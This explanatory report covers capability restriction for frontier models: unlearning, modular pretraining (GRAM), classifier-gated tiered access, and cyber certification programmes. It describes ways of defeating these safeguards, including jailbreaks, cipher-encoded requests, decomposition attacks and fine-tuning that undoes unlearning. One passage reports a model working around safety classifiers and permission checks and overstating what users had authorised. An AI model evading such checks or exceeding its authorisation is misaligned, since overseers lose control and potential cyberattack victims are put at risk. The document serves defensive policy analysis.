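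Methods differ mainly in how they define poor performance on the material to be removed. MaxEnt trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token when it reads text from the forget set. Circuit breaking pushes the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) away from their original pattern on harmful text and keeps them the same on harmless text.

Training a model to suppress a capability can make it look ignorant without removing the underlying knowledge, because the training ends when the outputs look right. It can achieve this by changing only how the network gets from stored knowledge to an answer. Retraining then only has to repair this route, which takes far fewer examples than teaching the subject. *Deep Ignorance* provides good evidence for this explanation. In its encyclopedia test, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on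 text unrelated to biological threats, which could hardly have taught the model what it then got right.

O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred steps, and often sooner. Unlearning is therefore a weak basis for publishing a model's weights, though it may still be worthwhile on a hosted model whose developer controls fine-tuning. Circuit breaking also helped against attacks that filtering alone could not stop.

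In an early proposal, *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried to make the retraining itself harder. They assumed that weights will eventually leak, as those of Meta's Llama had despite a restricted release. They wanted a model that would remain easy to adapt to other tasks but be so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would do better to start from scratch. A developer could do this by increasing either the number of examples or the amount of computation an attacker needs.

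During training, their method simulates an adversary who fine-tunes the model for the harmful task, and adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works less well. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a language model from being adapted to identify people's gender while leaving it able to classify their professions. Simpler methods, which trained against the harmful task without simulating the fine-tuning, did not make the attack much harder. The experiment did not involve anything close to the knowledge needed for a weapon, and later methods with the same aim have had trouble at larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use one of these, called TAR, because in earlier tests it had struggled to resist fine-tuning and had made models less fluent.

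### Training in modules

A filtered model lacks the same knowledge no matter who uses it. To give virologists one model, security researchers another and the public a third, a developer would have to train three models from scratch and keep all of them running. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), for getting all three from a single training run.

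Most language models are Transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes in a list of numbers representing the text and produces a new list. GRAM keeps one large block in each layer as the core and places a small extra block, or module, beside it for every restricted subject. The layer adds up the results:

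h<sub>out</sub> = Σ m<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

Here h<sub>in</sub> is the list of numbers that enters the layer, h<sub>out</sub> is the list that leaves it, E<sub>i</sub> is the calculation that block i performs, and m<sub>i</sub> is a switch set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). Block 1 is the core, and its switch is always on. Suppose that blocks 2 to 5 hold virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A virologist's version has the switches 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so each layer computes E<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + E<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>). To remove virology, the developer sets m<sub>2</sub> to 0 in every layer, or deletes the virology blocks from a copy of the model before publishing it. The other weights stay the same.

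Switching off a module only removes a subject if the knowledge is in that module, and ordinary training would spread it everywhere. In ordinary training, the computer processes a batch of text, measures the errors, and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce them. It then changes all the weights. GRAM uses the subject label on each batch to decide which weights change, a technique called gradient routing:

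- **General text.** The core runs and its weights change. In a set fraction of batches, one randomly chosen module runs and changes too, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
- **Text on a restricted subject.** The core and the matching module both run. The module's weights always change, but those of the core and the rest of the shared network change only in a set fraction of batches.

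The second fraction determines how well the model separates subjects. If the core never learns from virology papers, virology can be removed more cleanly, but the core misses anything in those papers that would help with other subjects. If it always learns from them, the core absorbs much of the virology, which then can't be switched off.

### Measuring what is left

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Raw losses are hard to compare, because early improvements take little computation and later ones take far more, so they convert each loss into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. The compute ratio is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the number it needed to reach its own final loss.

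If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and a reduced model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000, the reduced model's ratio for virology is 0.6. The ideal ratio is 1 or more for a subject the developer wants to keep and 0 for one it wants to remove. In practice, no useful model gets near 0, because knowing general English and science helps it predict any paper. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model knows 60% of the virology or could do 60% of a harmful task.

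The clearest figures come from a small trial on children's stories sorted by topic. Roland and colleagues treated four topics as restricted, then tried to recover the removed topics by fine-tuning on 128 passages from each.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
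| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, while fine-tuning restored almost everything that unlearning had suppressed. The researchers also gave the models the start of a story about a character who hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. With the module for alien encounters switched on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module was switched off, the continuation was still coherent but described tiny robots working in the fields.

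In the same trial, letting the core learn from restricted topics made removal less effective. The ratio for removed topics was 0.69 when the core never learned from restricted topics and 0.89 when it always did, and brief fine-tuning raised the latter to 0.97. Over the same range, the ratio for general stories improved from 0.90 to 0.97.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added roughly 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. They included general scientific papers in the general text so that a model without the virology module would still be trained on the format of a paper. Any remaining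 difference should then reflect the subject rather than the format.

The experiment compared five versions of a model, one with only general knowledge and four that each added a single subject. Filtering needed five training runs and produced five separate models. GRAM needed one run, with the same computation as the baseline, and produced one model with four modules of 49.2 million parameters each. It roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subject kept and on the subjects removed. MaxEnt again did worst, because fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

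This fine-tuning was a mild attack. It used 512 passages from each subject, about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text to attack their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited resources, and that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

A simpler alternative did just as well in this comparison. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze its weights, and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. This also requires only one full model. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together. Its virology score was high both with the virology module alone and with all four modules on, although it had never been trained with all four on at once. With the adapters, every score dropped when all were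 active.

GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off independently, so one training run gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the model, from general knowledge alone to all four subjects. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version. With ten subjects there would be 1,024 versions. So far Roland and colleagues have reported on only six of the 16: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. In a separate trial on the children's stories, they increased the number of modules to 20. The model still performed clearly better on kept topics than on removed ones, though the gap narrowed slightly.

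### Missing labels

Both filtering and GRAM rely on labels showing which documents belong to a restricted subject, and in a training set of realistic size some labels will be missing. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by hiding half of them when training models of 400 million parameters. Filtering left every unlabelled document in the general training text, so the filtered model learned from any unlabelled virology papers. GRAM ran the core and all the modules on unlabelled batches and updated all their weights.

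With every module switched off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. A lower ratio on these subjects means better removal. The tradeoff was a slightly lower ratio on general text, 0.96 against 0.99.

The researchers suggest that modules absorb unlabelled material. Once labelled papers have made one module good at virology, for example, further virology papers would mostly change that module, even if they were unlabelled. The researchers have not tested this mechanism directly, and they had to shrink the modules to make the method work well with missing labels. If the result holds for larger models, it would be GRAM's greatest advantage over filtering, because once a filter misses a document, nothing else keeps its contents out of the model.

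### Larger models and entangled subjects

A method that works on small models may fail on large ones, so Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In each case they kept virology and removed the other subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, while the ratio for general text changed little. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which help with every subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a field and so lose more when that field is removed.

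Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but partly because the test always gave the attacker the same half a million tokens, while the models' own training data grew about a hundredfold. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At the largest size, GRAM's score on virology was unexpectedly high, which they attributed to a change in their training procedure that they had not adjusted for.

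Nobody has reported a test of GRAM at the scale of the leading commercial models, and developers may not want to add complexity to training runs that are already difficult. All the leading developers also train their models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could either strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules. The published results measure only how well the models predict text, so they don't show whether a model without its virology module would be less help to someone working on a pathogen.

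Entangled subjects are a harder problem. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and removing it made the model worse at predicting such papers. But the core still learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, and the experience with Opus 5 suggests that general programming ability can give a model much of what it needs to find vulnerabilities.

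Modules also divide knowledge by subject rather than purpose, so a virology module switched on for a vaccine designer would contain much of the knowledge an attacker wants.

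## How can one model be served at different levels of restriction?

A developer can also leave a model's knowledge intact and restrict what each customer gets from it. The developer keeps one model on its servers and checks both what the account has permission to do and what the request or answer is about. A certified security researcher and an anonymous subscriber can then send the same request to the same model and get different results.

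### The path of a request

Suppose a bank employs a penetration tester to find weaknesses in its systems by attacking them. The tester asks one of Anthropic's Claude models to write an exploit for a known flaw in the bank's software.

The system first looks up the account and its access tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), administrators at a large customer assign a tier to a workspace or job role. The tester's workspace may therefore have permission for exploits, while the team that runs the bank's website has the same restrictions as the public.

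The system also has to work out what the request is about. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic does this in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and sends anything that seems to concern cybersecurity to a blocking classifier, which is itself a language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe adds little computation because the main model has to calculate the activations anyway. The classifier needs more, but it runs only on the traffic the probe sends it.

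Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks it was most worried about and attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model carries out by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible.

The classifier's categories determine what the system compares with the account's tier. When it put Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026, Anthropic published four categories for cybersecurity:

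| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, apart from classifier errors |

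The tester's exploit counts as high-risk dual use. Fable would block it, but one of Anthropic's tiers for certified organisations allows exploit development. No tier allows extortion or the mass destruction of data.

Finally, the system can answer the request, answer it and keep a record, pass it to a weaker model, or refuse it. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. These records could expose a decomposition attack.

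Responses milder than refusal are useful because most flagged sessions are harmless when attackers are rare. If 100 of a million sessions were malicious, a classifier that caught 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 honest users. A developer that closed every flagged account would be wrong about 99% of the time.

### Wybitul's framework

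Wybitul's 2025 framework also combines content categories, a verification requirement for each, and a graduated set of responses. Experts in each field would help the developer define the categories. Existing safety rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for this purpose. Work with a dangerous pathogen involves separate pieces of knowledge, such as how to obtain, grow and purify it and how to operate the equipment. Experts would rate each piece by how often it serves harmless or harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since its schedules list the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds. But Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

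If the developer requires verification only for requests that the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal instead of verifying. Safety need not suffer either if the check keeps out nearly all attackers. To stop decomposition attacks, however, the developer would also have to require verification for some questions that the model now answers freely. Wybitul expects this added burden on users to be small in pathogen biology.

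The system's response would depend on the risk and the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is confident that an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system could refuse and name the credential needed to receive it. In a borderline case, it could generate the answer, keep a fuller log and run another safety review before sending it. It could also tighten restrictions on accounts that repeatedly request restricted answers without the required credential.

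Wybitul compares three ways to build the part that recognises restricted content. One is to train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the right one. This resists attack well, but the developer could have to maintain dozens of models.

Another option is a single model with expert modules. If the model switches on its virology module to answer a question, an outside program detects this, checks whether the account has permission for virology and, if not, stops the answer. The check applies only when the model uses restricted knowledge, so someone asking about tax law never encounters it. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it. The design was purely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it. GRAM has since shown that training can concentrate a subject in a module, but its developers set the switches in advance,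 so it doesn't test whether a model would reliably switch on the right module by itself.

External classifiers are the most practical choice, since developers already use them and can update them without changing the main model. But they have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they guard. An attacker might write a request in a cipher that the main model can decode and the classifier can't. Anthropic's probe may reduce this gap because it uses the main model's own activations instead of interpreting the text separately.

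### Fable and Mythos

The clearest commercial example is Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, which are one model served at different levels of restriction. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the system told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

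A developer can lift some safeguards and keep others without training another model. When Mythos launched, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for a small group of security partners. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on.

Rerouting a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, because a student who asks an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer. Rerouting also limits what an attacker gains, as long as the classifier works. The cyber tests for Fable 5.1 triggered its classifiers so consistently that Anthropic judged its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. This is good evidence about undisguised requests but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would try to hide what they were doing. Nobody tried to do so in Anthropic's similar tests of Fable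 5.

Rerouting also requires a weaker model to receive the request. Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests, so sending it flagged requests would achieve little unless it had restrictions of its own. Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, according to its system card. As cheaper models improve, a developer has to guard each of them or keep an older model in service for flagged requests.

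### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this buffer the safety margin. With a wide margin, a request must look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block more disguised attacks but also more honest users.

The margin was widest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including requests for help with lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) described how the company narrowed the restriction. Staff took advice from internal and external experts and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about which content to allow. They produced new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, about 85%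 fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

Most of the gain went to patients, students and doctors, and much less to professional researchers. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Better classification can only partly solve this, because correctly identifying what a request is about doesn't always settle whether to allow it. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

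Cybersecurity has a similar difficulty. In July, Anthropic aimed to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. This is a sensible way to limit what attackers gain, but nobody can tell from a request to search code how obscure the flaws it finds will be. The rule also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic set a simpler rule for Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form computers run. This favors defenders, who usually have their own source code, over attackers, who often have only the compiled program. The rule helps less with open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and it also blocks some legitimate research on compiled programs.

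Anthropic also offers more limited access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Any business on the company's Enterprise plan can use the product without direct access to Mythos. The product restricts customers to using the strong model for one purpose.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI monitored use of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for suspicious cyber activity and automatically rerouted high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*. It initially applied these checks to accounts, so a developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the stronger model until they joined Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for certified users. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases, which would let the developer keep using the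 stronger model for their other requests.

Users could see in their request logs which model had answered. Without this record, a programmer might mistake a weak answer for the stronger model's best. But the logs also let an attacker work out which wording set off the monitor.

By May 2026 OpenAI had three levels: GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for specialised work such as penetration testing. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests, each shown at two neighbouring levels.

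| Request | Default GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for a published flaw, with documentation | Refused, and offered defensive help such as a tool to detect affected versions | Wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on | No example |
| Try the exploit on a live system | No example | Refused, and offered to help check and update the user's own systems | Built the attack tool and used it to break into a test service |

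The first request has an obvious defensive use, since someone who has just installed a patch can run the exploit to confirm that it no longer works. The second request involves a real target rather than a demonstration, and nothing in its wording shows that the user has permission to attack it. At the highest level of access, OpenAI therefore relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring what they do. The company expects to broaden access as it gets better at establishing who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

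OpenAI chose both examples, so they show its policy but not how consistently the models follow it. The levels don't all work in the same way. Trusted Access reduces refusals caused by classifiers but still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, by contrast, to be more permissive. It did not intend this version to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to score higher on every cyber test.

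GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits. Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak were to get more complex functions later.

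In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research "in scope". In security testing, the scope is the set of systems the tester has permission to attack. A model that reliably stayed in scope would address the problem in OpenAI's second example, where the user's identity alone could not establish that the target was legitimate.

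### Compared with removing the capability

Serving one model at several levels is cheaper than filtering, and the restrictions are much faster to change. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Within weeks, someone found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both Fable and Mythos. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

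The same episode shows that this arrangement can be brittle. Before launch, Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, techniques that unlock a wide range of harmful requests, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A classifier that has withstood every known attack can still fail against a new one, and the model behind it still has its full capability.

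Developers also train the model itself to refuse malicious requests, but the evidence suggests that this defence is weaker than the classifiers. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5, when tested as an independent worker without the extra safeguards it has in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. A model may also get around a block while trying to finish a legitimate job. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with others in which it launched helper programs without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored.

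Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, made a broader objection when Fable 5 appeared. "Constraints at the interface don't change the underlying math," he said, predicting that attackers would go straight for the capability (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). While the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, most attackers can reach the capability only through the interface, so the constraint has value. But someone who stole the weights would have Mythos without passing any check, whereas someone who stole a filtered model would still have to supply the missing knowledge.

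The account check must also be secure. An attacker who takes over a certified account doesn't need a jailbreak, because the system is supposed to answer that account's requests. OpenAI therefore requires extra login security from members who use its most permissive models.

Easy adjustment can also work against safety, since a developer can loosen a classifier as quickly as it can tighten one. In September, Anthropic said that some users would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) linked the change to a major complaint from developers. It quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had said from the start that it was being cautious and would reduce false alarms, so the change may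 reflect better classifiers. But commercial pressure mostly favours looser settings, because customers notice every harmless request that a classifier blocks, while a missed attack may go unseen.

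## How do users become certified, and for what?

A developer that offers a model at several levels of access has to decide which customers get the permissive ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both require an application, in which a person or organisation proves their identity, describes their intended work and accepts security rules. The company then grants or refuses a tier. Google also keeps the most cyber-capable configuration of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model behind a separate tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

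### What an applicant can prove

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Both companies use Persona, a verification firm. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, not a scan or photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

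These checks connect an account to a real person or company, but they don't show that the person can competently test a bank's defences. Applicants for the higher tiers therefore need evidence of skill, such as the OSCP, a professional certificate that candidates earn by breaking into test systems. A criminal could pass the same exam, so proof of skill is weak evidence of honesty.

Permission to attack a particular system is harder to establish because it changes with every job. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, employees who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Most of those tests take place after the team applies, so the confirmation is a promise about how the team will behave.

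Documents can't prove what a user intends to do. Anthropic bans any request with "stated malicious intent" in every tier, but a malicious user has no reason to state it. OpenAI says on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect its checks to stop all misuse and that it also relies on other safeguards.

Certification also assesses the applicant at one point in time, but the account may stay open for years. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving identity at enrolment from protecting the account at later logins. A login check can show that someone holds the right key, but a colleague who borrows an employee's key will also pass.

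### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic started with a small group of organisations that it chose itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave them its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. Axios reported that about 40 organisations were getting access at that point. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give the people who maintain critical software time to find and repair flaws before attackers got an equally capable model.

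Security professionals outside that group could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program. It was free and had one level of access, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier and did not have to reapply for the current models. Two days later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

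Access has widened a great deal in eight months. As of December 2026, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

### The three tiers

Every tier covers the same models, but higher tiers permit organisations to do more dangerous work. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of the start of December.

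| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
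| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

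Specialized Access is for teams that test things like flight operating systems, power grids and the networks banks use to send each other money. An applicant must show that it has permission to attack such systems and must list the tasks it can't do with Red Team Access, so running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

Every administrator of an organisation in Anthropic's developer console takes up a seat, and if the organisation exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until the total comes back down. A company with 70 testers and six other people as administrators would use 76 seats and be locked out. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application can hold a seat. This makes it harder for access to spread unnoticed through a large company, and leaves fewer insiders who could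 abuse it.

Some activities are off limits to everybody:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference

The evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An in-house red team has to show that its employer takes security seriously, for example with a current certificate for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 or a programme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also name the team and its leader, and prove its competence through certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams have to provide similar information about the team but don't have to document a wider security programme.

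Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But organisations attest to their own security controls, so a company that falsely claims to run background checks might go undetected until something goes wrong.

Anthropic can still turn down an honest, competent organisation because of what could happen to the access after it is granted. In an October version of the rules, Anthropic said it considers whether someone might divert the capability or compel the organisation to give them access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

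Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with six employees wants Mythos 5.2 to write exploits for flaws in its clients' systems. Most testing firms need only one proof of their standing. It could be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of security response teams, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This firm has none of these. It therefore has to supply all of the following:

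- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services, for which its own website will do
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The age requirement stops a criminal from setting up a company one week and applying the next. The certificates tie the application to named people who have a career to lose. The redacted document is weaker evidence, because the firm may have written it and can remove the details needed to verify it.

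The firm also needs an Enterprise or developer account to apply, because Anthropic's Team plan, which a business of this size might well use, qualifies only for Defense Access. An owner or administrator submits the application, goes through the identity check, and attests that the firm meets the security requirements, which are the same for firms of any size.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but decisions were taking longer in December because of high demand. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. This lets it analyse malware or confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but not run penetration tests or develop attack tools.

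The firm can also use this time to improve its application. Anthropic lets members of every tier look for flaws independently in other organisations' software, as long as they follow the rules of a bug bounty programme (which rewards people who report flaws) or disclose what they find in a coordinated way. A CVE credit earned this way would give the firm one of the proofs it originally lacked.

To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval in addition to Red Team Access. A tier by itself covers only what Anthropic calls internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Attacking clients' systems counts as external use, and doing so without the second approval breaks the programme's terms and is grounds for removal.

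Anthropic has good reason to do this, since the first approval establishes only who the firm is, and its clients could be anyone. If certified firms could freely share the model's output, an attacker could hire one instead of applying. Anthropic argued in August that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer a model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert is much less dangerous.

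The firm would therefore register its testing as a managed service. Its own employees operate the model and review the results, and the client gets a finished report or repaired code without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. The firm explains how the service runs and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. A firm that waited for Red Team Access before filing this second application would need about three weeks in total, if Anthropic met both targets.

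The firm could apply sooner, since Anthropic accepts these applications from members of any tier. Presumably it could then offer clients only the defensive work that Defense Access permits. A client with its own Red Team Access can't lend it to the firm, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing company apply.

The managed-service rules reduce the reseller problem but don't remove it. A penetration test report explains how to break into the tested system, so a client who lied about owning that system would receive instructions for attacking someone else's. Anthropic requires that the client own or operate the system, but it relies on the firm, which deals with the client, to check.

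Software products carry more risk than services because no employee stands between the customer and the model. By December Anthropic was accepting applications for "constrained" products, such as a scanner whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It accepted these only for defensive work and with data retention on. It did not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

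### Customers whose data the provider may not keep

Members of the Cyber Verification Program normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, including decomposition attacks. Anthropic also requires human review of the warnings its automated systems raise. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join.

Some customers can't accept these terms, for instance because they handle information that they aren't allowed to leave with a supplier. Anthropic lets organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models use the programme for internal work with nothing retained. Anthropic still checks identity in these cases, but it gives up much of the evidence that would reveal a certified user who later turned to crime.

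Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. How well this protects against misuse will depend on whether investigators can access the data when they need it. OpenAI treats data retention separately from cyber access, so a customer approved for cyber access must still request an exemption from retention. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised cyber model, customers with an exemption generally must also set up an extra arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

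### How OpenAI tightened its entry rules

OpenAI began with a lighter check open to more people. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals went through automated identity verification and companies could request access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, and the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

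OpenAI's next changes to the programme mostly concerned account security. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red, and told all individual members to get a hardware security key. It set a deadline of 1 September, then extended it to 1 October for existing members.

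Under the August reorganisation, the lower tier, Blue, changes little for the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

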